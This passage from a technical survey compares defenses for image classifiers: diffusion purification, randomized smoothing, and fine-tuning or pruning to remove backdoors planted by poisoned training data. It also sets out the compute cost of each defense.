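Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures in how defenders train their preprocessors. Defenders usually attack the classifier alone and train the preprocessor to remove the resulting changes. The training therefore never includes attacks designed with the preprocessor in mind.

Joint Adversarial Training based Pre-processing (JATP), proposed in 2021, attacks the preprocessor and classifier together at every training step, then updates only the preprocessor. One main part of the loss keeps the preprocessor's output close to the clean image, and the other penalizes wrong answers and disturbed internal features in the classifier.

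The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained classifier. The PGD attack had full access to both networks.

| Preprocessor | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.38% | 43.29% |
| APE-G | 82.54% | 27.35% |
| HGD | 82.64% | 7.86% |
| NRP | 82.43% | 13.71% |
| JATP | 83.65% | 41.65% |

The three older preprocessors did a lot of harm because they gave the attacker an extra network to exploit, which could amplify the attack. In one test, preprocessing increased the average distance between attacked and clean pictures from 7.51 to 18.68.

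JATP removed most of this harm, but the classifier was still slightly more robust without a preprocessor. A variant that trained the preprocessor and a classifier together did a little better, at 43.89%. Zhou and colleagues trained the preprocessor against one classifier and then used it with three others, so a buyer could use it without access to the purchased model's weights. However, all of these classifiers had adversarial training, so the results don't show whether JATP can protect an ordinary classifier, and protecting one is the main reason to want a preprocessor.

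### Diffusion purification

Nie and colleagues' own defense, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model that someone has already trained on clean pictures. Such a model has a time scale from 0, a clean picture, to 1, pure noise. DiffPure processes a query in three steps:

1. Add random noise to the picture, up to a chosen time t*.
2. Run the diffusion model backward from t* to 0, removing a little noise at each step.
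3. Give the result to the classifier.

The first step uses the formula

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

where α falls from 1 toward 0 as t* increases. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, so the picture keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. These models typically use pixel values from −1 to 1, where a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.063. The noise is therefore about five times as large as the attacker's change, but objects are still recognizable through it.

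Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and attacked pictures easier to tell apart, which favors a large t*, meaning more noise. But they also proved an upper bound on the distance between the purified picture and the clean one that grows with t*, which favors a small t*. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much erases what the picture shows, so the diffusion model may generate a picture of something else.

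Experiments show that adding more noise improves robustness up to a point but lowers clean accuracy. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) tested against an attacker who knew the random noise in advance. Robust accuracy was 0.1% with 10 noise steps, 8.6% with 50 and 35.3% with 150. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) used a different attack and went up to 300 steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 200 steps, while clean accuracy fell throughout. On this scale, t* = 0.1 is 100 steps.

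In its first evaluations, DiffPure with a wide network on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 89.02% and a robust accuracy of 70.64% under AutoAttack, over five points above the best adversarially trained network of that size in the comparison. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 67.79% and its robust accuracy 40.93%. DiffPure also seemed to handle attacks that adversarial training doesn't cover. Under an attack that slightly bends the picture, it kept 55.0% accuracy, compared with 4.8% for a network trained on L∞ attacks.

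DiffPure makes classification much slower. Classifying one CIFAR-10 picture on a graphics card took 10.56 seconds with DiffPure, compared with 0.055 seconds without it. The time grows in proportion to t*, and Nie and colleagues considered the method unsuitable for real-time use.

### Stronger tests of diffusion purification

A proper attack on DiffPure requires the gradient through about a hundred passes of a large network, and computing it takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation. The method is exact in theory but has numerical errors in practice.

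The DiffPure paper also tested the defense with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Accuracy was 85.42%, higher than under AutoAttack, and the paper presented this as direct evidence that gradient masking wasn't a problem. DiffPure had thus passed one of the checks on Athalye and colleagues' list of warning signs, but later tests showed that its reported robust accuracy was far too high.

Lee and Kim approximated the gradient by running the purifier with fewer denoising steps, which fit in memory. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, computed it one segment at a time and also made the intermediate pictures deviate from their usual path. *ADBM* (2024) used the full gradient and averaged it over many random draws. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, also computed exact gradients and judged each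 attacked picture by its average result over 50 purifications. The table compares these results on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Evaluation of DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | 46.88% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | 42.75% |

The close agreement among the middle three is partly a coincidence. When Du and colleagues reran the attack from *DiffAttack* and counted successes their own way, accuracy under attack was between 55% and 62%. They explain that some earlier tests counted an attack as successful as soon as one random purification failed, which makes the attack look stronger than it is. Their own attack was the strongest in the table even though they did not count this way.

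DiffPure's robust accuracy of 42.75% is close to the 44.04% on RobustBench for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues from 2017. DiffPure's clean accuracy is much higher, at 93.33% against 87.14%. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ.

Other purifiers lost more. Lee and Kim reduced the robust accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, from 75.59% to 24.06%. GDMP guides the denoising to keep the result similar to the query, which also helps preserve the attack. The version with the highest clean accuracy, 93.75%, had a robust accuracy of only 6.88%, while turning off the guidance gave 38.44%. DISCO, which redraws pictures without a diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to 0%. Du and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of an older purifier, which uses an energy-based model, from 54.90% to 6.08%.

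On ImageNet, Kang and colleagues lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 40.93% to 28.13%.

AutoAttack was too weak here. With the same gradients, Lee and Kim measured 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with averaging over random draws. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that several studies have found the same weakness.

Lee and Kim also built a better purifier, which adds and removes noise in eight rounds of increasing strength. In their tests it reached 55.82% robust accuracy, about ten points below an adversarially trained network of the same size. It averages ten runs of 470 denoising steps each, so at the speed Nie and colleagues measured, purifying one image would take more than eight minutes.

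### How much of the robustness is randomness

Liu and Wei found that DiffPure moves attacked pictures further from the originals. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the clean picture rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. Most of that movement comes from DiffPure's random noise, which changes the output far more than the attack does.

Fixing the purifier's random draws makes it possible to separate how much the purifier weakens the attacker's change from how much its randomness hinders the attack. With the draws fixed, purification shrank a small region of images around the original to about a quarter of its radius, so it does weaken the attacker's change. But when the attack used the same draws as the test, robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet, which shows that most of the measured robustness came from the attacker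 not knowing the draws.

In their first paper, Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising with a deterministic version. Robust accuracy dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. They saw this as a reason to keep the randomness.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) goes further and argues that these models cannot remove adversarial changes. This seems a little too strong given Liu and Wei's 23.7%, since an ordinary classifier would be close to zero.

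Which figure a defender should use is debatable. A real attacker can't know random numbers that the defender hasn't drawn yet, so 23.7% is too pessimistic for a single attempt, but an attacker can often try again. If a picture fools the system on 30% of draws, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The defender can prevent this by averaging over many draws, but the average barely changes between queries, so the attacker again faces a nearly fixed system. Du and colleagues tested this averaged system, so their 42.75% is the more useful figure.

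Attacks outside the usual budget of 8/255 can do even more damage. According to *TARO* (2026), an attack called DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0% on CIFAR-10. DiffBreak makes smooth, natural-looking changes that a denoiser has trouble recognizing as noise. Because it doesn't keep to that budget, the result isn't comparable with those in the table.

DiffPure works very well against an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier. When Nie and colleagues attacked only the classifier and then purified the images, accuracy was 89.58%. However, it is risky to rely on the attacker not learning about the defense.

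### Randomized smoothing

All of these robust accuracies could fall again when someone finds a better attack. Randomized smoothing offers a certificate instead, a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The answer is a majority vote over many copies of the picture, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p, and p is more than half, the vote stays the same for every change with an L2 size below

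R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99.

Suppose σ is 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the model labels 90% of noisy copies of a picture "boot". The certified radius is then 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The proof works for any classifier because the noise itself limits what an attacker can achieve. Shifting the picture by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily when d is small compared with σ. In the worst case, the shift lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by d/σ. A shift of 0.16 lowers it from 1.28 to 0.64, so "boot" still gets at least 74% of the votes. A shift of 0.32 lowers it to zero, or half the votes, and the guarantee ends.

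The defender has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, and so uses a lower bound that is wrong at most, say, one time in a thousand. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies get the label "boot", using this bound lowers the radius from 0.32 to about 0.31. The reduction is greater for large radii. The table shows the largest radius the defender can certify at σ = 0.25, when every copy gets the same label.

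| Noisy copies | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before. Even the last figure is too small for the usual L∞ test on CIFAR-10, where an attacker who shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes a change with an L2 size of 1.74. A larger σ would extend the radius but make the pictures harder to classify, the same tradeoff DiffPure faces.

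### Adding a denoiser to an ordinary classifier

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy pictures, so p is often low and the radius small or zero. The usual remedy is to train the classifier on noisy pictures.

Denoised smoothing avoids that training. If D is a ready-made denoiser and f is the existing classifier, each vote is

f(D(x + noise))

The proof applies to any function that turns a noisy picture into a label, and D followed by f is such a function. The defender can therefore use the same formula for R without changing the weights of f, so this is purely an after-training defense. A poor denoiser lowers p, so the defender can certify only a smaller radius or none at all, but any certificate is still valid.

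Liu and Wei report that Nicholas Carlini and another group of colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser and obtained useful certificates. DiffPure is similar, but it gives a single answer without counting votes, so it provides no certificate. Its noise at t* = 0.1 corresponds to a σ of about 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale. Even if it took a vote over 100,000 noisy copies and all received the same label, the certified radius would be only about 0.65.

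The denoiser also has to be fast. At 10.56 seconds per copy, DiffPure would take 29 hours to purify 10,000 copies of one picture, unless the defender ran many in parallel. Someone who can reach the classifier only over the internet can still use denoised smoothing, because it needs only the classifier's labels. However, each certificate would take thousands of paid queries.

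## Fine-tuning and pruning against poisoned training data

A backdoor is stored in a model's weights, which input processing does not change. A defender can try to prevent the backdoor from forming during initial training, or to remove it from the trained model.

### Training on low-loss examples

A network usually learns patterns that many examples share before it memorizes individual examples with wrong labels. Early in training, a low loss therefore suggests that a label is correct. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, used this to train on data with many wrong labels. They train two networks side by side from different random weights, and do the following with each batch:

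1. Each network computes its loss on every example.
2. Each network selects the examples with the lowest loss.
3. Each network updates its weights on the examples that the other one selected.

The networks swap examples because a network that trained on its own selection would reinforce its own mistakes. Over ten epochs, the share of each batch they drop rises from zero to τ, the defender's estimate of the fraction of labels that are wrong.

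In the hardest CIFAR-10 test, 45% of the images in each class were mislabeled as one particular other class. Ordinary training reached 49.50% accuracy on clean test images, and co-teaching reached 72.62%. But co-teaching's accuracy depends heavily on τ, the estimated share of wrong labels. On handwritten digits with the same kind of noise, accuracy was 87.63% when τ matched the true share, 97.89% when τ was 1.25 times the true share, and 69.47% when it was 1.5 times.

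### When the poison has the lowest loss

A network learns a backdoor trigger that always comes with the same label more easily than a wrong label on an ordinary picture. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, each poisoning 10% of the pictures. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs, while the loss on clean examples fell slowly. Co-teaching keeps examples with low loss, so it would probably keep those poisoned examples and drop difficult clean ones. Han and colleagues tested co-teaching only on wrong labels, so their results are no evidence that it protects against backdoors.

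Anti-backdoor learning relies on this reversal. It widens the gap in loss between clean and poisoned examples by pushing an example's loss back up whenever the loss drops below 0.5. Clean examples tend to stay near that level, while many poisoned ones still fall below it. The method then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and trains the model to unlearn them. This small sample can be enough because the poisoned examples usually share a target label.

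The method fails if it isolates clean examples instead of poisoned ones. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested it in *BackdoorBench* against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. When 10% of the training set was poisoned, all 500 isolated images were poisoned. At 5%, none were, so the model unlearned 500 clean images and kept the backdoor.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, compared the gradients of poisoned and clean clothing pictures. The poisoned ones had longer gradients that pointed in a different direction. A defender can limit the length of every example's gradient g without knowing which examples are poisoned:

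g ← g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

Suppose the limit C is 1, a clean example has a gradient of length 0.5 and a poisoned one has a gradient of length 10. Clipping reduces the poisoned example's effect on the weights from that of 20 clean examples to that of two. The training program also adds random noise, which partly hides the direction of the clipped gradient.

Hong and colleagues found that differentially private training, which Borgnia and colleagues also tested, was useful against poisoned data even with settings too weak to protect privacy. It halved the loss of accuracy caused by randomly flipped labels. It also stopped an attack that used one poisoned example to get one chosen picture misclassified, and attacks that used several poisoned examples needed more of them to succeed.

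Clipping gradients and adding noise to them did little against one strong attack on overall accuracy, though Hong and colleagues consider that attack unrealistic. Clipping limits each example's influence on the model, but the effects of many poisoned examples can still add up if they change the model in the same way, as when a backdoor attacker adds a patch to 6,000 of 60,000 pictures. Borgnia and colleagues found that strong noise also lowers accuracy on clean data.

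### Fine-tuning on a small clean set

Someone who downloads a finished model cannot control how it was trained. The simplest repair is to fine-tune it on trusted images, though some classification schemes count this as a during-training defense. Papers on repair often assume the defender has 1% of the training set, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10. *BackdoorBench* uses 5%, and Duddu and colleagues use 10%.

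Clean pictures may not change the neurons that matter. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, explain why with the usual formula for a neuron's output:

h = max(0, w · a + b)

Here a is the output of the previous layer, w holds the neuron's weights and b is its bias, a constant. If the sum is negative, h is zero and a tiny change in w leaves it at zero, so the gradient is zero too. A neuron that responds only to the trigger outputs zero for every clean picture, so fine-tuning never changes its weights.

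Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate removes backdoors more effectively but lowers clean accuracy more. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) used 500 clean images to fine-tune CIFAR-10 models backdoored by six attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 97.6% to 12.4%, and clean accuracy fell by 3.5 points. When they doubled the learning rate, attack success fell to 3.0%, but clean accuracy fell by 7.0 points. Large steps destroy useful features, and 500 images are too few to relearn them well.

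Poisoning more of the training data can make a backdoor easier to remove. In one case that *BackdoorBench* examines, a model trained on 5% poisoned data labeled 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning, so it had little left to learn from them. A model trained on 10% poisoned data labeled 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed its activations much more.

Researchers disagree about which layers to change. Duddu and colleagues retrain only the last ones, while *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) recommends tuning the whole model. When the downloaded model was an encoder, which turns pictures into features for the user's own classifier, tuning the whole model removed backdoors within a few epochs. Users have to fine-tune in that situation anyway, so the defense adds no work. Ordinary fine-tuning was less reliable in a second setting, transfer learning,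 and the paper proposes a stronger version for it.

*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tunes a single layer, because tuning every layer takes more compute and may reduce clean accuracy. A fast version of the method in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) changes even less, only the singular values of the weight matrices, which set how strongly each matrix stretches its input. Both papers found that backdoored models converge to weights where a small change raises the loss sharply, and both methods move the model toward weights where the loss changes more gradually. The second paper states that nothing guarantees the backdoor is gone.

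### Fine-Pruning

Since fine-tuning can miss silent neurons, Liu and colleagues remove those first:

1. Run clean pictures through the model and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the least active neuron and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Repeat step 2 until clean accuracy drops below a chosen threshold.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

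The table gives attack success rates for three backdoored models.

| Task | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Clean accuracy rose by 2.4 points on traffic signs and fell by at most 0.2 points elsewhere. The traffic-sign attack is harder to stop because any wrong label counts as a success.

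Liu and colleagues also designed an attack on the pruning step. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its inactive neurons, trains the rest on poisoned data and then puts the inactive ones back as decoys. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes the decoys first. On face recognition, pruning alone didn't stop this attack until accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23%.

Fine-tuning works well against the pruning-aware attack, which puts the backdoor in neurons that also respond to ordinary features. Clean inputs activate those neurons, so training on clean data can change them. Fine-Pruning, which prunes the network and then fine-tunes it, reduced the attack's success rate to 0% on faces and spoken digits and to 36.6% on traffic signs.

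### How much to prune

Suppose the last convolutional layer has ten neurons. Four respond to nothing, two respond only to the trigger, one responds strongly to the trigger and weakly to boots, and three respond to clothing. The defender removes them in order of their activation on clean pictures, with these invented results:

| Neurons removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
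| 0 | 92% | 100% |
| 4 | 92% | 100% |
| 6 | 92% | 40% |
| 7 | 89% | 3% |
| 8 | 75% | 2% |

A defender who accepts losing one point of accuracy can remove six neurons, but the attack still works 40% of the time. Accepting a four-point loss lets the defender remove a seventh, after which the attack almost never works. Removing an eighth lowers accuracy by another 14 points and barely reduces the attack's success rate further.

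A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't see the last column and has to choose a threshold from clean accuracy alone. Liu and colleagues stopped pruning once clean accuracy had dropped by more than four points. Before any fine-tuning, this left attack success rates of 0% on faces, 13% on spoken digits and 35% on traffic signs. Fine-tuning afterward can recover some of the lost accuracy, which makes a strict threshold easier to accept.

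### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang look for neurons that are easy to disturb rather than silent ones. They attack a model by changing each neuron's weights and bias by up to 40%. Suppose the weighted inputs to a backdoor neuron add up to 1.0 on a clean picture and its bias is −1.2. The sum is −0.2, so the neuron is silent. If the attack raises the weights by 40% and shrinks the bias by 40%, the sum becomes 1.4 − 0.72 = 0.68, and the neuron fires without any trigger. When Wu and Wang disturbed backdoored models in this way, the models gave the attacker's target label to most of the clean pictures they misclassified.

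Their method gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that scales its weights w, and then solves

min over m of [ α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights or bias by that neuron's own number. L is the loss on clean pictures, and δ and ξ are the changes to the weights and biases. This has the same form as adversarial training, except that the attack changes neurons instead of pixels. In practice the program does the following:

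1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Take one gradient step to find changes to the neurons that raise the loss.
3. Adjust the masks to lower a weighted sum of the ordinary loss (weight α = 0.2) and the loss under attack (weight 0.8).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 2,000 rounds, then remove every neuron whose mask is below 0.2.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning can set its masks with 500 clean images because it masks neurons rather than individual weights, and the ResNet-18 used in the tests has only 4,810 neurons but about 11 million weights. Across the six attacks, it lowered the average attack success rate to 1.2% and reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Fine-Pruning left the success rate at 21.3% and reduced clean accuracy by 2.0 points. Adversarial Neuron Pruning took 242 seconds, compared with 94 for ordinary fine-tuning and 1,427 for Fine-Pruning.

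Mask thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 worked on all four network designs that Wu and Wang tried. The strength of the attack on the neurons has to be set more carefully. Against a trigger blended faintly into the whole picture, a 40% budget with one gradient step left an attack success rate of 0.46%, but ten steps left 31.34% because too many healthy neurons began to look suspicious. With a 10% budget, the rate was 65.19% after one step and 0.90% after ten. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure these rates, so Wu and Wang suggest tuning the settings on a known backdoor, such as BadNets, and then using them on the suspect model.

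### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) first make the model forget its ordinary task by raising its loss on 500 clean pictures until its accuracy is close to random guessing. This leaves the backdoor mostly intact. They then train the model to classify the same pictures again, but only by scaling whole filters (groups of weights that act together) by numbers between 0 and 1, which is too coarse to undo the forgetting exactly. The filters scaled to near zero tend to be the ones the backdoor uses, so the defender removes them from the original model.

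The table gives average attack success rate, then clean accuracy. It covers twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and five on a 12-class part of ImageNet.

| Defense | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.34% / 93.54% | 93.89% / 88.98% |
| Fine-Pruning | 56.45% / 85.75% | 91.17% / 81.48% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 14.25% / 90.64% | 18.43% / 72.91% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 5.03% / 92.18% | 8.87% / 85.91% |

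Adversarial Neuron Pruning did much worse in this test than in its original paper, partly because the test included harder attacks. One of these attacks, which makes backdoor features overlap with clean ones, still succeeded 74.75% of the time after pruning.

The newer method works poorly when the attacker poisons 1% of the data or less, and it badly damages small networks such as EfficientNet. More clean data can also make it perform worse. In the worst cases, accuracy on clean images fell from nearly 90% with 500 clean images to below 30% with 5,000. Li and colleagues suspect that the method removes healthy neurons when a trigger covers the whole image.

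An adaptive attack disturbed the neurons the method would target and then fine-tuned the model. This raised the attack success rate after pruning to 18.09%.

### Tests across many attacks

*BackdoorBench* makes it possible to compare repairs outside the papers that proposed them. It reports 11,492 results from 12 attacks and 16 defenses, with four datasets, four network designs and poison shares from 0.1% to 10%. It scores each defense with

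score = (drop in attack success − loss of clean accuracy + 1) / 2

where a negative drop or loss counts as zero. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1.

Most defenses handled BadNets easily. The blended trigger was hard for all of them on all four datasets, though it is one of the older attacks. Adversarial Neuron Pruning did well on three datasets but much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. According to the benchmark, the spectral signatures detector is quite ineffective on every dataset, much worse than Tran and colleagues' own tests with simple triggers would suggest.

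Even with a low attack success rate, a repaired model may still mislabel pictures that contain the trigger. On CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, repaired models usually gave these pictures their correct labels again. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the models often gave them a wrong label other than the one the attacker had chosen, so the attacker could still cause mistakes.

### Backdoors that return

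Even when a repaired model passes all of these tests, the backdoor may be easy to bring back. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained repaired models for five more epochs on 1,000 pictures. Most were clean, but a few were poisoned. The poisoned pictures numbered less than 1% of those in the original attack, or fewer than 25 if that attack poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10.

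After this, attacks again succeeded about 82% of the time on average against models repaired with Adversarial Neuron Pruning, and about 85% of the time against models repaired with FST, a strong fine-tuning method. Models that had never had a backdoor barely picked one up from the same pictures, so the repaired models must have kept part of theirs. The experiment doesn't show that backdoors return after fine-tuning on clean data alone. The risk is greater for an owner who keeps updating the model with data from the source that supplied the original poison.

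Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without changing the repaired model. They trained a small network to add a faint change to each picture containing the trigger, so that the repaired model responded as a retrained copy of it would. Each pixel could change by up to 16/255, and attack success rose by 66 percentage points on average. Training the small network requires the retrained copy, although they describe the attack as using queries alone. The attack is less effective when the attacker doesn't know which repair method the defender used. Changes made for one method had an average success rate of 32.1% on models repaired with others.

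To find out why some repairs last, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored one. For ordinary repairs, attack success rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. They compared this with an ideal repair, in which a defender who knows the trigger fine-tunes the model on correctly labeled pictures that contain it. That model resisted the attack until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. Its attack success rate also stayed low after the five extra epochs, averaging 2.22% in one CIFAR-10 test.

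The paper's method, Path-Aware Minimization, tries to move the model far from the backdoored weights without knowing the trigger. It uses an existing tool to reconstruct an approximate trigger. At each fine-tuning step, it computes the gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored weights, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies that gradient to the current weights. In the same CIFAR-10 test, the attack success rate was 2.24% after the repair and 4.55% after the extra epochs. The repair lowered clean accuracy from 94.57% to 92.68%.

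The method looks weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where attack success rose to 7.48% after the extra epochs and the repair lowered clean accuracy by almost five points. Min and colleagues also used different step sizes for different attacks on CIFAR-10, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the attack. But they found that results change little once the step is large enough, and they suggest choosing it by monitoring clean accuracy.

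### What a repair costs per query

A defender prunes a model once, and later queries need no extra step, whereas input processing must run for every query. Wu and Wang needed 242 seconds to repair a model. In that time, DiffPure could purify about 23 pictures at the speed Nie and colleagues measured, though the two teams used different hardware. Duddu and colleagues put both kinds of defense in the after-training stage.

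Pruning can also make a model faster. Liu and colleagues note that engineers used it to reduce computation before anyone used it against backdoors. Setting a neuron's weights to zero doesn't reduce computation by itself, because the computer still multiplies by the zeros. To make the model faster, the defender has to delete the neuron and fold its bias into the next layer.

The time pruning saves depends on how many neurons it removes. Liu and colleagues had to remove 68% to 82% of the neurons in one layer before the attacks began to fail. Adversarial Neuron Pruning stopped the blended trigger by removing 233 of 4,810 neurons, about 5% of the network, so it would save little time.

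## Compute cost and clean accuracy compared across stages

A defense can cost compute once, as pruning does, or with every query, as DiffPure does. A simple formula covers both cases:

extra compute = F + N × q

F is the one-time compute, N is the number of queries the model answers while in service, and q is the extra compute per query.

Papers often report ratios instead. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) defines training overhead as the training cost of the defended model divided by that of the undefended one, and inference overhead as the same ratio for time per query. Training overhead includes any extra network the defense needs, so the cost of training a diffusion model for purification belongs in F. Comparing a training overhead of 11 with an inference overhead of 101 requires knowing N.

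| Defense | One-time cost (F) | Cost per query (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Almost nothing for crops and blends, a lot for training a generative model | None |
| Data sanitization | Often an extra training run | None |
| Adversarial training | Up to about K extra training runs for K attack steps | None |
| Fine-tuning | A short run on a small clean set | None |
| Pruning | A short search for suspicious neurons | None, or a small saving |
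| Input processing | None with a ready-made filter, otherwise the cost of training one | Almost nothing for JPEG compression, 100 or more forward passes for diffusion purification |

Detectors such as STRIP also add to q, because checking ten altered copies of a query takes ten extra forward passes. Other detectors compare the predictions of several versions of the model, according to *TimeGuard* (2026).

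The stage is therefore a good guide to when a defense uses extra compute, except after training, where pruning runs once but input processing runs on every query. Randomized smoothing is another exception. Duddu and colleagues place it during training, but its voting adds compute to every query.

### A break-even example

Suppose a defender has 50,000 training pictures and trains for 100 epochs. Adversarial training adds ten forward-backward passes per picture in each epoch, and each of these costs as much as three forward passes. The extra one-time cost is

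50,000 × 100 × 10 × 3 = 150 million forward passes

Suppose a ready-made purifier costs 100 forward passes per query. It will have used the same amount of compute after 1.5 million queries.

In a small service that answers 1,000 queries a day, the purifier would take just over four years to use as much compute as adversarial training added, so it may well use less compute over the life of the model. In a large service with a million queries a day, it would reach that amount in 36 hours and use 243 times as much after a year.

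The break-even point moves a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| None | 1,500,000 queries |
| Each attack step costs two forward passes, as Bartoldson and colleagues count it | 1,000,000 |
| One attack step instead of ten | 150,000 |
| Forty attack steps instead of ten | 6,000,000 |
| The purifier costs 191 forward passes, as DiffPure's timings suggest | 785,000 |
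| Smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies replaces the purifier | 15,000 |

Compute requirements differ widely even among methods of the same kind. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) proposes a method that took 12.7 seconds per epoch, while adversarial training with 40 attack steps took 8.7 times as long. The method uses about as much compute as 2.8 attack steps, so single-step training still uses less.

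### Measured times

The example assumes that a forward pass takes as long in training as in service. Training programs process pictures in large batches, which uses a graphics card efficiently, while a service may have to answer queries one at a time. Nie and colleagues needed 0.055 seconds to classify one picture without DiffPure. At that speed, 150 million forward passes would take 95 days. Yet *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) reports that a full run of Mądry and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 took about 1 hour and 22 minutes on one processor. That run used a smaller network and probably much faster hardware, but batching likely explains much of the difference. A service that can't batch its queries would reach the break-even point much sooner.

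*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) reports timings for its during-training and query-time defenses, both run on the same graphics card. The first trains the model on randomly varied attacks. The second estimates which clean training examples an attacker could have turned into the query, then combines the model's predictions for those examples.

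On handwritten digits, the during-training defense increased the time per training batch from 2.48 to 4.69 milliseconds. The query-time defense increased the time per query from 1.60 to 2,470 milliseconds. If training takes 100 epochs on 60,000 pictures in batches of 128, the during-training defense adds about 104 seconds in total, about as long as 42 defended queries take.

The difference was much smaller on tabular data with few features. For a dataset on wine quality, a defended query took 3.39 milliseconds, about five times as long as an ordinary one. Training was slightly faster with the defense than without it, which Arce and colleagues think may be because they had optimized the ordinary training code less.

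### Clean accuracy and protection

Duddu and colleagues tested three defenses, each on its own, on clothing pictures (FMNIST) and face photographs (UTKFace). For the photographs, the model only has to classify whether a person is under 30. The table gives average percentages over five runs, with standard deviations. "Robust" means robust accuracy and "attack" means attack success rate.

| Defense | FMNIST: clean accuracy | FMNIST: protection | UTKFace: clean accuracy | UTKFace: protection |
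|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.97 ± 0.18 | Robust 7.96 ± 1.24, attack 99.95 ± 0.04 | 80.28 ± 1.26 | Robust 0.00 ± 0.00, attack 99.98 ± 0.05 |
| Adversarial training | 86.93 ± 0.23 | Robust 76.59 ± 0.28 | 73.38 ± 1.15 | Robust 37.38 ± 1.30 |
| Fine-tuning | 89.38 ± 0.28 | Attack 9.94 ± 0.24 | 79.02 ± 0.30 | Attack 56.62 ± 37.83 |
| Pruning | 86.48 ± 2.35 | Attack 66.44 ± 21.30 | 65.42 ± 3.27 | Attack 8.59 ± 16.41 |

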